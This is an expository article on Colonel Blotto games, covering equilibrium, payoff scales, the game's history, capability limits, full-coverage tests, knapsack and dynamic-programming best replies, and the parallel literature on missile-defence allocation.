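# Colonel Blotto games: dividing limited forces among contested sites

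## The game and what must be specified before solving it

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited forces among several places without seeing each other's division, and the larger force at each place takes it. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. The first applications were military. In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020) also list parties that spread campaign money over districts, companies that spread a research budget over possible drugs, and firms that advertise to the same consumers. In all of these, a player who commits slightly more than the rival gets the whole prize, and the rival's effort is wasted.

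In a small example, Blue has 12 units of force, Red has 8, and they contest four sites of equal worth. The larger force wins each site, and Blue wins ties. A player's total force is its budget, written X for Blue and Y for Red, and unused force is worth nothing at the end. An allocation lists the amount a player sends to each site. No amount can be negative, and the total cannot exceed the budget. If Blue chooses (3, 3, 3, 3) and Red chooses (4, 4, 0, 0), each takes two sites. If Red chooses (2, 2, 2, 2), Blue takes all four.

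### Strategies, equilibrium and value

A player who settles on one allocation is playing a pure strategy. In this game, a pure strategy serves either side badly if the opponent can foresee it. Blue's two weakest sites never hold more than 6 units between them, so Red can win both by placing one more unit than Blue at each, which takes at most 8 units. Blue can therefore guarantee at most two sites, and (3, 3, 3, 3) guarantees two because Red would need 12 units to win three. If Blue can foresee Red's allocation, Red wins nothing, because Blue has enough units to match any allocation of 8 units site by site and Blue wins ties.

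So no pair of pure strategies is stable. Blue always has a reply that wins four sites, and Red always has one that holds Blue to two, so whatever the outcome, at least one of them could do better by switching. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a similar argument for equal budgets. A player who knows the opponent's allocation can abandon one site where the opponent has sent forces, spread the forces this frees over the other sites, and win all of them.

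Both players do better with a mixed strategy, which is a rule for choosing the allocation at random. Suppose Red picks one of the four sites at random and sends all 8 units there. Even if Blue knows this rule, its 12 units can match 8 at only one site, so Red wins a site three times in four. Red's expected number of sites is therefore 0.75, compared with zero for any allocation Blue could predict. Red also has better mixed strategies than this one.

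A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, pure or mixed, from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Blotto game is also constant-sum: the sites Blue takes and the sites Red takes always add up to four, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For constant-sum games with finitely many allocations, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that an equilibrium exists and that the most Blue can guarantee itself equals the least Red can hold it to. This number is the value of the game. When force is divisible, there are infinitely many possible allocations, and proving that an equilibrium exists requires another theorem. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use one by Dasgupta and Maskin.

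All equilibria of a constant-sum game give each player the same payoff. Suppose instead that Blue expected 2.5 sites in one equilibrium and 3 in another. Red's strategy in the first must hold Blue to at most 2.5 whatever Blue does, or Blue would switch. Blue's strategy in the second must win at least 3 whatever Red does, because Red gains whatever Blue loses and would otherwise switch. If Blue played its strategy from the second equilibrium against Red's from the first, Blue would have to get at least 3 and at most 2.5, which is impossible. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, adds that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that Blue's strategy from one and Red's from another also form an equilibrium. The players therefore do not need to coordinate on an equilibrium, and each needs to find only one equilibrium strategy.

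If force is divisible, the value of the example game to Blue is two thirds of the sites, or 2⅔ of the four. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for control engineers, gives the stronger player's share as 1 − Y/(2X). With n equal sites, the formula holds when Y/X is between 2/n and 1. It applies here because Y/X is 8/12 and 2/n is 1/2.

### Two payoff scales

Papers on Blotto games report payoffs on two scales, and it is easy to misread one as the other. The first is the share of sites won, with a tied site usually split in half. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) uses it, and so does Roberson, in *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, his doctoral dissertation. The second is the net score, meaning sites won minus sites lost, divided by the number of sites, with a tied site counting zero. Dziubiński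 uses this one. The conversion is

share = (1 + net)/2.

To check it, let a player win w sites, lose l and tie t, with w + l + t = n. Then 1 + net = (n + w − l)/n = (2w + t)/n, half of which is the share, (w + t/2)/n. *Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein and Shoham, 1989) gives an example with four mountain passes, where Blue takes two, Red takes one and the fourth is tied. Blue's net score is 1/4 and its share is 5/8. In the running example, Blue's share of 2/3 corresponds to a net score of 1/3, and a reader who mistook that 1/3 for a share would conclude that the stronger side loses. When the players are equal, the value is 1/2 as a share and 0 as a net score.

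When sites differ in worth, the conversion still holds with site values in place of site counts. It fails when the two figures come from games with different tie rules.

### Early history

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) notes that Borel's 1921 paper considered both forces that can be divided freely and forces that come in whole units. Borel gave no general solution, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit his paper with the first description of pure and mixed strategies in the game theory literature. In 1938 Borel and Jean Ville solved the case of three equal sites and equal budgets. Dziubiński and several other historians of the problem give this date, but Paarporn and Marden give 1921.

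Gross and Wagner studied the game next in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a June 1950 memorandum from RAND, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force. In their version, Colonel Blotto and an unnamed enemy attack a number of hills. They solved the game for two hills, for three hills with equal budgets, and for more than three equally valuable hills with equal budgets. Four equal sites with budgets of 12 and 8 fall outside all three cases. No general solution for unequal budgets and three or more equal sites appeared until Brian Roberson's 2006 paper.

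The name Colonel Blotto was already in use when RAND adopted it, though Gross and Wagner often get the credit, for instance in *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (Rinott, Scarsini and Yu, 2012). Grometstein and Shoham traced it to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote as if his readers already knew the colonel, and from there to *The Week-End Problems Book* (1933) by Hubert Phillips, who set puzzles under the name "Caliban". In Phillips's puzzle, Blotto commands four units against three hostile ones spread over four fortresses, and he scores for enemy units overcome as well as for fortresses. Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the first appearance to a Caliban book of 1924.

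### What the modeller has to decide

The running example makes several choices about the rules that other papers make differently. A published solution applies only to a game with the same rules, so we go through these choices below.

**Site values.** Sites may be equal, as here, or differ in worth. If both players agree on each site's worth, the payoff is the total worth of the sites taken, and the game stays constant-sum. If they disagree, the argument that the game has a single value no longer applies. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, found whole ranges of such games, not just isolated cases, that have several equilibria with different payoffs.

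Adding up values also assumes that each site matters by itself. Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues study a contest in which the player who takes the larger total value wins outright, so a narrow lead is worth as much as winning every site. In Grometstein and Shoham's game, an attacker fires missiles first at a radar and then at the base it protects, and if the radar falls, every missile sent to the base gets through. A stretch of road or pipeline can likewise count as one site, but it usually has value only together with others.

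**Divisible or whole units.** Money, fuel and staff hours can be divided more or less freely, but ships and patrols come in whole units. With whole units, Blue has 455 ways to place all 12 and Red has 165 ways to place all 8, so a computer could list every pairing. Exact formulas are harder to find for whole units. Dziubiński solves many cases with unequal budgets but leaves a band of intermediate budgets open, while for divisible force and equal sites the values are known for all budgets.

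The tie rule affects how many sites each player wins. Suppose Blue plays (3, 3, 3, 3) and Red plays (3, 3, 2, 0). Blue takes four sites if ties go to Blue, three if the players split each tied site, and two if ties go to Red. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) covers all three rules with one parameter, α, the fraction of a tied site that one player receives. The other player receives 1 − α. If a tied site instead counts for nobody and each player scores only its own wins, the rule falls outside this family and the game is no longer constant-sum.

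When force is divisible, the tie rule often matters little. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* proves that with equal budgets no single amount has positive probability in equilibrium, so two players almost never send exactly the same force to a site. When force comes in whole units, ties are common and the rule changes the game. The rule also matters when there is a limit on what a player may send to one site. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows this for a closely related contest, an auction in which the loser also pays. Under a binding limit, both bidders bid exactly the limit with positive probability, so the tie rule becomes decisive. In the running example, suppose neither side can send more than 3 units to a site. If ties go to Blue, Blue wins every site with (3, 3, 3, 3), but if the players split ties, Red can guarantee at least one site's worth with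 (3, 3, 2, 0).

**Timing and information.** Both players move once, at the same time. Each knows the budgets, the site values and the rules, but not the other's allocation. In the example above with divisible force, Blue falls from 2⅔ sites to 2 if Red sees Blue's allocation before choosing, and Red falls from 1⅓ sites to none if Blue sees Red's. Secrecy is therefore worth twice as much to Red, the weaker side, in this example. A model that assumes secrecy where one side has good reconnaissance will give the wrong answer.

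**Unused force.** Montero and colleagues call budgets "use-it-or-lose-it" when leftover force has no value, as in the example. Gross and Wagner require each side to send everything it has, while Vu and Loiseau let a player send less. With use-it-or-lose-it budgets, the two versions are equivalent because extra force at a site never hurts. If players can keep unspent money or fuel, they have a reason to hold some back, and the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Solutions for that case are rare. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) mentions only one earlier paper on it, by Roberson and Dmitriy Kvasov in 2010.

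**Certainty of the result.** In a Blotto game, the larger force at a site always wins, however small its margin. Rinott and colleagues study a contest between two teams of gladiators in which a fighter of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Under this rule, small margins bring small advantages, and equilibria in pure strategies exist, with the stronger team always dividing its strength equally among its members. Much of the need for randomisation in Blotto games thus comes from the all-or-nothing rule, and a modeller should check that this rule fits the contest.

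### Four limits on capability

Red can be "weaker" in several ways. It may have less force in total. It may face a cap on the force it can send to any one site, written c when the cap is the same everywhere and c_i when it varies by site. It may have a site-count limit, which restricts how many sites it can contest at once. Or each of its units may be less effective than one of Blue's. These weaknesses have different consequences, as small changes to the running example show.

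| Red's capability | Most sites Red can win against (3, 3, 3, 3) | Red's chance of a site if it sends all it can to one site chosen by lot and Blue knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 8, no other limit | 2 | 3/4 |
| Budget cut to 6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Budget 8, cap of 3 per site | 0 | 0 |
| Budget 8, site-count limit of 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Budget 8, each unit worth half of Blue's | 1 | 1/4 |

The cap hurts Red most here, even though Red keeps all 8 units, because it prevents Red from concentrating them. The site-count limit still allows concentration. If Red can contest only one site, it is as dangerous there as before, and Blue still cannot match it at more than one site.

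The literature treats the four limits unevenly. Nearly every paper includes a budget. Hart, in *Allocation Games with Caps*, solves a simplified game with caps, which he calls Captain Lotto. Boix-Adserà and colleagues come close to a site-count limit with "Boolean Blotto", in which a player sends either one unit or nothing to each site, so the budget is the number of sites it can enter. Because that game also caps each site at one unit, it cannot represent a player who may enter only two sites but can send a large force to both. A player may also be unable to reach certain sites, and *Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) points out that Roberson's 2006 solution assumes that both players can reach every site.

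Vu and Loiseau give the standard way to write effectiveness. If Blue sends x_i to site i and Red sends y_i, Blue wins when x_i > q_i y_i − p_i. Here q_i is the number of Blue's units that one of Red's is worth at that site, and p_i is Blue's advantage in forces already in place there, which do not count against the budget. If q_i is the same everywhere and p_i is zero, lowering Red's effectiveness is equivalent to shrinking its budget. At q = 1/2, for example, Red's 8 units are worth 4 of Blue's. If q_i varies from site to site, no single budget adjustment has the same effect, because the worth of Red's force depends on where Red sends it.

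Limits can also combine to make part of a budget unusable. If Red has 8 units, a cap of 3 per site and a site-count limit of 2, it can use only 6 units.

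## Testing whether one side can hold every valuable site

A player with enough force does not need to randomise, because one fixed allocation gives full coverage, winning every site whatever the opponent does. Checking for full coverage takes one addition and one comparison, so a modeller should do it before looking for a mixed strategy.

### The condition and its proof

At site i, Red can send no more than its budget Y and no more than its cap there, c_i. The smaller of these two numbers is the required force:

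r_i = min(Y, c_i).

Because ties go to Blue, Blue is sure of site i if it sends r_i there and unsure if it sends less. Blue can therefore be certain of every site exactly when

X ≥ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

and Blue can itself place r_i at each site i. Sites worth nothing drop out of the sum.

To prove this, suppose first that both conditions hold. Blue sends r_i to each site, Red cannot exceed r_i anywhere, and Blue wins every site. Now suppose that the sum exceeds X. Whatever allocation Blue chooses, at least one site gets less than r_i, since otherwise Blue would use more than X. Red can take that site by sending r_i, which is within its budget and its cap. Red can also take a site if Blue has enough force in total but its own cap keeps it below r_i there.

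Blue cannot guarantee holding every site by randomising, because every allocation it might draw leaves at least one site short. If Red picks one of the n sites with equal probability and sends the required force there, it attacks a short site with probability at least 1/n.

Without caps, r_i equals Y at every site and the condition becomes X ≥ nY. In the running example, Blue would need 4 × 8 = 32 units, but it has 12. With 31 units, Blue can send 8 to each of three sites and 7 to the fourth, chosen at random. Red can send more than 7 units to only one site, so it wins a site one time in four, and by the argument above Blue cannot do better. The 32nd unit therefore gains Blue a quarter of a site on average, and a 33rd adds nothing.

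A cap on the force Red can send to any one site can greatly reduce what Blue needs. With a cap of 3 units, the force Blue needs at each site falls from 8 to 3, and the total falls from 32 to 12, which Blue has. Blue still needs more than Red's 8 units, because Red can reach the cap at only two sites and Blue does not know which two. But Blue no longer needs to know Red's budget, since 3 units at each site would hold all four even if Red had 100 units under the same cap. Without the cap, Blue needs four more units for every unit it adds to its estimate of Red's budget.

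Limiting the number of sites Red can contest does not lower the threshold. Even if Red can contest only one site, it can still send min(Y, c_i) there, so every r_i stays the same, and Red needs only one attack, on the weakest site, to defeat full coverage. Paarporn and Marden describe a related game in which an attacker wins by taking any one site. In equilibrium, that attacker puts all its forces on a single site chosen at random, so a one-site limit would not affect it. But if Blue can contest only three of the four sites, it cannot hold all four, however large its budget.

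The side with less total force can sometimes pass the test. Suppose there are four sites, and Blue has 12 units but can send no more than 1 to any site. Red has 8 units and loses ties, so it needs more than 1 unit at each site. It can place 2 at each and hold all four for certain. If either player has per-site caps, the test is worth running for both.

When Blue passes the test, its covering allocation forms a pure-strategy equilibrium with any allocation by Red. When neither player has caps and X lies between Y and nY, no pure equilibrium exists, for the same reason as in the running example. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, by Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, also awards ties to the stronger player, and notes that most games where both players expect to win something have no pure equilibrium.

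The test also assumes that budgets are hard limits. Many papers use the General Lotto game because it is easier to solve, but in that version each side must stay within its budget only on average, so Red can sometimes send more than Y to a site. If Blue has 32 units and Red has 8 on four equal sites, Paarporn and Marden's formula for that game gives Blue 7/8 of the total, or 3.5 sites instead of 4.

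### Other tie rules and whole units

If the players split a tied site, Blue must outnumber Red there to win all of it. With divisible force, Blue needs slightly more than r_i at each site, so X must exceed the sum of the required forces. In the example with a cap of 3, any amount above 12 units is enough, but exactly 12 is not.

With whole units, "slightly more" means one more unit at every site. Blue then needs r_1 + … + r_n + n units in total, so the requirement rises from 32 to 36 without caps and from 12 to 16 with a cap of 3 on Red. Blue needs one unit even at a site Red cannot reach, because zero against zero is a tie. If ties go to Blue, the original condition still holds with whole units, except that fractional caps round down, so a cap of 3.5 counts as 3.

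Dziubiński states the whole-unit result for equal sites without caps, with tied sites counting for neither player. If Red has fewer than ⌊X/n⌋ units (X/n rounded down), any allocation with at least ⌊X/n⌋ units at every site is a dominant strategy for Blue, meaning that no other allocation does better against anything Red might do. Blue wins every site however Red allocates its units. This agrees with the sum above, since Y < ⌊X/n⌋ is equivalent to X ≥ n(Y + 1). With 12 units on four sites, ⌊12/4⌋ is 3, so Blue has full coverage against a Red with at most 2 units. If ties went to Blue, it would have full coverage against 3 units.

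When Red has 3 units and ties count for neither side, the even spread (3, 3, 3, 3) is not Blue's best strategy. Red can send all 3 units to one site and tie it, which leaves Blue with a net score of 3/4. Blue does better by assigning 4, 4, 3 and 1 units to the sites in random order. If Red attacks one site with all 3 units, Blue wins that site half the time, ties it a quarter of the time and loses it a quarter of the time, and it always wins the other three. Blue's expected net score is therefore (3 + 1/4)/4 = 13/16, and it is the same if Red splits its units 2 and 1 or 1, 1 and 1. Red can hold Blue to 13/16 by sending all 3 units to a random site, so 13/16 is the value of the game. Dziubiński lists the even spread as optimal in this case too, which the calculation contradicts.

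### Choosing which sites to hold when force falls short

If Blue cannot cover everything, it may still want to be certain of holding some sites. The proof above applies to any group of sites, so Blue can guarantee holding a group exactly when its budget covers the required force at every site in it. Blue then wants the group with the greatest total value among those it can hold. This is the knapsack problem from optimisation, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

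If Red has no caps, Blue needs Y units to hold any site, so it takes the ⌊X/Y⌋ most valuable ones. Caps that differ from site to site make the choice harder. Suppose Blue has 12 units and Red has 8, and Red can send at most 7, 5, 4 and 3 units to four sites worth 10, 7, 6 and 3.

| Site | Required force | Value | Value per unit of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.40 |
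| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Full coverage would take 19 units, and Blue has only 12. Sites 1 and 2 together take exactly 12 units and are worth 17. A natural shortcut, choosing sites in order of value per unit, yields less. Blue takes site 3, then site 1, which uses 11 units for a value of 16 and leaves one unit, too few to secure another site.

No other group does better. If Blue could hold part of a site and receive the same fraction of its value, the shortcut would be optimal, and the spare unit would hold a fifth of site 2. The total would be 16 + 7/5 = 17.4. Holding only whole sites cannot give a higher total, and since all the values are whole numbers, Blue can secure at most 17.

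For longer lists, dynamic programming finds the best group by considering one site at a time. Let F_k(b) be the greatest value that b units can secure among the first k sites. If b is at least r_k, then

F_k(b) = max{F_{k−1}(b), v_k + F_{k−1}(b − r_k)},

where v_k is the value of site k. The two terms correspond to leaving the site out and putting it in. If b is less than r_k, the site must stay out. With the first two sites, 12 units secure 17. Putting in site 3 leaves 8 units for the first two, for a total of 6 + 10 = 16. Putting in site 4 leaves 9 units for the first three, for a total of 3 + 13 = 16. Neither improves on 17.

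*Survey of Investigations into the Missile Allocation Problem* (Chow, 1985) gives dynamic programming and Lagrange multipliers as the two methods for a more general problem, dividing a defence budget among targets when the attack is known. A Lagrange multiplier sets a minimum value per unit of force, and Blue holds every site above that minimum. In the four-site case, the Lagrange method misses the best answer. A minimum between 1.40 and 1.43 selects sites 1 and 3, which use 11 units. A slightly lower minimum adds site 2 and raises the total to 16 units. No minimum selects sites 1 and 2 without site 3, because site 3 offers more value per unit than either.

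The knapsack calculation ignores that Red cannot attack every site at full strength at once. Because of this limit, a fixed allocation that leaves all sites a little short could in principle guarantee more value than one that secures a few, but it cannot do so here. If Blue leaves site 1 short, Red can take it, and Blue keeps at most 16. If Blue covers site 1, it has 5 units left, and Red's 8 are enough to take every other site that Blue has not fully covered. Blue then does best to cover site 2 with those 5 units, which again guarantees 17.

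Partial coverage can also protect a player who knows less than the opponent about the sites' values. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) considers the case where the better-informed player is weaker. If the number of sites, n, is even, a stronger player with more than n/2 times the weaker player's budget can completely cover half of them. Covering the half with the greater expected value gives the stronger player an expected net score of at least zero. The opponent's knowledge does not help at the covered sites, because the force needed there depends on the opponent's budget, not on the site's value. In the running example this would take just over 16 units, and Blue has only 12.

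### Three guarantees for the same forces

In the running example without caps, Blue can guarantee any one of three results, depending on how it allocates its force. It can hold one named site for certain by sending 8 units there. It can hold two sites for certain by spreading its force evenly, but Red decides which two. It can guarantee an expected 2⅔ sites by randomising, a figure that comes from solving the whole game.

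When n sites are equally valuable, spreading X units evenly across them guarantees holding the most sites of any fixed allocation. In any allocation, the k weakest sites have a combined total of at most kX/n units, and the even spread reaches this maximum for every k. Red, with Y units, can take k sites from an even spread only if Y is greater than kX/n.

The next table shows how the guarantees change with Blue's budget when Red has 8 divisible units and there are four equal sites. The averages for budgets from 8 to 16 come from Paarporn and Marden's formula.

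| Blue's budget | Named sites held for certain | Number of sites guaranteed by an even spread | Expected sites from randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At equal budgets, randomising doubles the number of sites Blue can expect. At 16 units it adds nothing, because an even spread already guarantees three sites. The number guaranteed by an even spread rises in steps, at budgets of 8, 10⅔, 16 and 32, so Blue's 12 units guarantee no more than 10⅔ would. Chow reports the same pattern for missile defence when the attacker moves last and all weapons work perfectly. The value the defender can save rises only at certain stockpile sizes.

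The right guarantee depends on what Blue cares about. If one site is a headquarters that must not fall, Blue has to send 8 units there. That leaves only 4 units for the other three sites, and Red can take all three. By protecting the headquarters, Blue can guarantee holding only one site instead of two.

The average of 2⅔ is useful if Blue plays many times or cares only about the expected number of sites, but Blue can do worse in a single play. For example, if Blue draws (6, 3, 2, 1) and Red draws (0, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5), Blue keeps only one site. The average also depends on Red not seeing Blue's draw, although Red may know the rule that produced it. The other two guarantees hold even if Blue publishes its allocation.

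### The same problem in missile defence

During the Cold War, military analysts studied the same problem with interceptors and warheads. The defender divides interceptors among targets, the attacker divides warheads among them, and a target falls if more warheads arrive than its interceptors can stop. Much of Chow's survey summarises a 1972 monograph by A. Ross Eckler and Stefan Burr, which Chow describes as the first comprehensive survey of this literature. Washburn's article *Blotto Politics* cites Eckler and Burr alongside work on Blotto games by Borel, Gross and Wagner, and Roberson.

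Chow gives the condition for fully covering two targets when every weapon and interceptor works perfectly. If the attacker has A weapons and the defender has D interceptors, the defender can save both targets when D ≥ 2A by placing at least A interceptors at each. The attacker can destroy both when A ≥ 2D + 2 by sending at least D + 1 weapons to each. The attacker needs the extra weapon at each target because each interceptor stops one weapon, so equal numbers save the target.

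The missile literature also separates cases by whether either side sees the other's allocation before choosing its own. For identical targets, the case where the attacker sees the defence first gives a lower bound on the share of targets saved, and the defender does best to treat all targets equally. The case where the defender sees the attack first gives an upper bound. When neither sees the other's allocation, the problem becomes a game in mixed strategies, with a value between these bounds. Chow adds that linear programming can handle upper limits on what either side sends to one target, so caps were already part of this work.

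Real interceptors can miss, so matching the attack no longer guarantees that the target survives. Washburn (2000), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, works out a case with one target, three attacking weapons and seven interceptors. An attacking weapon that gets through destroys the target with probability 0.8, and each interceptor stops its weapon with probability 0.5. The defender does best by assigning 2, 2 and 3 interceptors to the three weapons, and the target then survives with probability (1 − 0.8 × 0.25)² × (1 − 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.576. Even with more than twice as many interceptors as there are attacking weapons, the defender loses the target 42% of the time.

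Karr (1981), in *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons*, assumes that a country will generally have too few interceptors for all its targets, and proposes defending the more valuable ones and leaving the rest. The defended targets must remain more attractive to the attacker than the undefended ones until they fall, since otherwise the attacker goes elsewhere and the interceptors are wasted. This defense is meant to make the attacker use up weapons, but a large enough attack still destroys everything.

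Choosing the most valuable sites first gives the right answer in the four-site case above, but it does not solve the knapsack problem in general. If site 1 required 12 units, this rule would secure a value of 10, while sites 2, 3 and 4 together would give 16.

Karr's rule is part of the Prim-Read deployment, a method for defending against attacks of unknown size. The defender limits the damage the attacker can expect per weapon sent, instead of asking for certainty. Washburn gives an example with a single target and the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. To keep the chance of destruction at or below 0.3 per attacking weapon, the defender needs 2 interceptors for the first weapon and 1 each for the second and third. The chance of losing the target is then 0.2 after one weapon, 0.52 after two and 0.71 after three, against limits of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. From the fourth weapon on, the limit exceeds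 1, so the defender needs no more interceptors.

*Robust Preallocated Preferential Defense Model* describes an attacker who knows how many interceptors there are but not where they are, and who chooses the size of the attack from a given range. The defender doesn't know the size chosen, so it looks for a strategy that works well over the whole range, though it may not be the best for any one size.

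Prim-Read deployments assume that the attacker can discover the defence before choosing its targets. Washburn thinks these deployments are probably a mistake when the attacker cannot. With several identical targets, a Prim-Read defence protects them all equally, but the defender might do better to secretly abandon half and defend the rest strongly.

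## Finding best replies and solving the two-site game

How well an allocation does depends on what the opponent sends to each site. A best reply is an allocation that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. Best replies can also be used to test for equilibrium, and with two sites they lead to a complete solution that can be checked by hand.

### Replying to a known allocation

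A player who knows the opponent's allocation knows how many units it needs to win each site. Red needs slightly more than the x_i units Blue has at site i. Blue wins ties, so it needs only Red's y_i units. Red can therefore take any group of sites where Blue's forces add up to less than Red's total, Y, and Blue can take any group where Red's forces add up to no more than Blue's total, X. The best reply is to take the most valuable such group.

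If Blue allocates (3, 3, 3, 3), Red needs just over 6 units to win two sites and just over 9 to win three, so it can win two with its 8 units. If Red's allocation is fixed, Blue needs at most 8 of its 12 units to win all four sites. No pair of fixed allocations is an equilibrium, because Blue's best reply always wins all four sites and Red's always wins at least two.

When sites differ in value, finding the best reply is a knapsack problem, with the opponent's forces as the weights. Suppose Red has 8 units and Blue sends (5, 4, 2, 1) to sites worth 9, 7, 3 and 1. Red does best to take sites 1 and 3, which require just over 7 units and are worth 12. Sites 2, 3 and 4 require the same number but are worth 11. Red can't add site 4 to sites 1 and 3, because that would require just over 8 units. If forces must be whole units, the four sites require 6, 5, 3 and 2 units respectively, and Red can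 take sites worth at most 10.

### Replying to a mixed strategy

Against a mixed strategy, a site no longer has a single price. Each amount of force buys a probability of winning. Let F_i(x) be a player's probability of winning site i with x units, and v_i the value of the site. The best reply then maximises

v_1F_1(x_1) + v_2F_2(x_2) + … + v_nF_n(x_n)

over all allocations within the budget. For Blue, F_i(x) is the probability that Red sends x or less to site i. For Red, it is the probability that Blue sends strictly less than x. If the players split tied sites, F_i(x) is the probability that the opponent sends less than x plus half the probability that it sends exactly x.

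The sum uses only the marginal distributions, meaning the probabilities of the different amounts at each site taken separately. The expected total is the sum of the expected winnings at each site, even when the amounts at different sites depend on each other. Suppose Red tosses a coin to choose between (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 4), or instead between (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 4). Under either rule, each site gets 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise. If Blue plays (4, 4, 2, 2), it wins either four sites or two against the first rule and always three against the second, so it expects three in both cases. Blue's best reply to either rule is to send 4 units to each of three sites, which wins 3.5 sites on average.

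The joint distribution still matters. If Blue needed at least three sites to win the whole contest, (4, 4, 2, 2) would succeed half the time against the first rule and always against the second. The joint distribution must also keep every draw within the budget. If Red tossed a separate coin at each site, the marginal distributions would be unchanged, but Red would need more than 8 units five times in sixteen. Roberson therefore splits the best-reply problem into two parts: a distribution for each site and a rule that combines these distributions into allocations.

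### Equal marginal gains

When the probabilities of winning rise smoothly, a player can improve an allocation by moving a little force from a site where the last unit adds less to one where it adds more. No such move helps at a best reply, so the marginal gain v_iF_i′(x_i), where F_i′ is the slope of F_i, must be equal at all sites that receive force, as long as the player has no cap. At sites that receive none, the marginal gain must be no higher than this.

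For example, suppose three sites are worth 1, 1 and 2, and Red cuts its 8 units at two random points and sends one piece to each site. Blue's probability of winning a site with x units is then 1 − (1 − x/8)², and its marginal gain per unit there is v_i(1 − x/8)/4. With 4 units at each site, another unit gains Blue about 0.125 at either of the first two sites and 0.25 at the third, so Blue should move force to the third. The marginal gains are equal, at 0.15 per unit, when Blue sends (3.2, 3.2, 5.6), which raises its expected winnings from 3 to 3.1 out of a possible 4.

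Equal marginal gains guarantee a best reply only if each additional unit at a site gains no more than the one before. Otherwise, an allocation that meets this condition can be the worst one. Suppose Red has 8 units to divide between two equal sites, and its chance of winning either with y units is (y/8)². Blue can produce these odds by drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and sending 8√u units to one site and 8√(1 − u) to the other, for a total that never exceeds 12. If Red sends 4 units to each site, its marginal gains are equal but it wins only half a site on average, whereas sending all 8 to one site wins it a whole site.

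The condition also helps explain why the lottery version of the game has pure equilibria, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) notes. In the standard lottery, as in the gladiator fights, x units beat y with probability x/(x + y), so each extra unit at a site gains less than the last. If Blue sends 3 units to each of four sites and Red sends 2, each side's marginal gain is the same at every site, and neither can improve by moving units. Blue expects to win 2.4 sites.

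Best replies can also fail to exist, because the payoff jumps at ties. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, therefore measure a reply by the payoff it can approach. Suppose Blue always sends 3 units to the first of two sites and an amount drawn evenly between 0 and 9 to the second. Red, who has 8 units, wants to send just over 3 to the first site and the rest to the second. Red can expect to win arbitrarily close to 1 + 5/9 sites but never exactly that many, because sending more than 3 units to the first site leaves less than 5 for the second.

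### Dynamic programming for whole units

With whole units, F_i rises in jumps and has no useful slope. Rinott and colleagues credit the mathematician Richard Bellman with showing, in 1969, how to use dynamic programming on Blotto games. To find a best reply, the method adds one site at a time. Let G_k(b) be the most a player can expect from the first k sites with b units. Then

G_k(b) = max{v_kF_k(x) + G_{k−1}(b − x)},

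where x runs over the whole numbers from 0 to b. The knapsack calculation only decided whether to include a site, while this one decides how many units to send there.

Suppose Red sends 5, 3, 0 and 0 units to the four sites in random order. At any site, Blue wins with probability 1/2 if it sends fewer than 3 units, 3/4 if it sends 3 or 4, and 1 if it sends 5 or more, so Blue only needs to consider sending 0, 3 or 5. When the calculation reaches the fourth site, it has already found the best result for every budget on the first three.

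| Units at site 4 | Chance of winning it | Units left for the other three sites | Most Blue can expect there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 9 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Blue has several best replies, including (3, 3, 3, 3) and (5, 5, 0, 0), and each is worth three sites. Red's rule therefore guarantees Red one site on average, compared with 0.75 when Red sends all 8 units to a random site.

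In such a small game, Blue could try all 455 of its allocations. With 100 units and ten sites, there are about four trillion allocations, but the recurrence needs only about 41,000 comparisons.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Let U_B be the most Blue can expect against Red's proposed strategy, U_R the most Red can expect against Blue's, and V the total value of the sites. The two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when

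U_B + U_R = V.

When the players use the proposed strategies against each other, their expected payoffs add up to V, and neither player's payoff can exceed the maximum that player could get against the other's strategy. If the two maxima also add up to V, both players are already getting the most they can. If the maxima add up to more, the excess is the amount Blue could gain by switching alone plus the amount Red could. Bichler and Ghosh use this excess to measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium.

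Checking the pure allocations that use the whole budget is enough to find each maximum, because a mixed reply only averages the results of pure ones and extra force never worsens the result. Every allocation a player might draw from a proposed strategy must also respect the player's budget and any caps.

For example, if Blue plays (3, 3, 3, 3) and Red plays 5, 3, 0 and 0 in random order, Blue gets 3 sites and Red gets 1. Blue can expect at most 3 sites against Red's strategy, but Red could win 2 against Blue's by switching to (4, 4, 0, 0), so the maxima add up to 5 instead of 4. The check still shows that the value of the game lies between 2 and 3, because Blue's strategy guarantees at least 2 sites and Red's holds Blue to at most 3.

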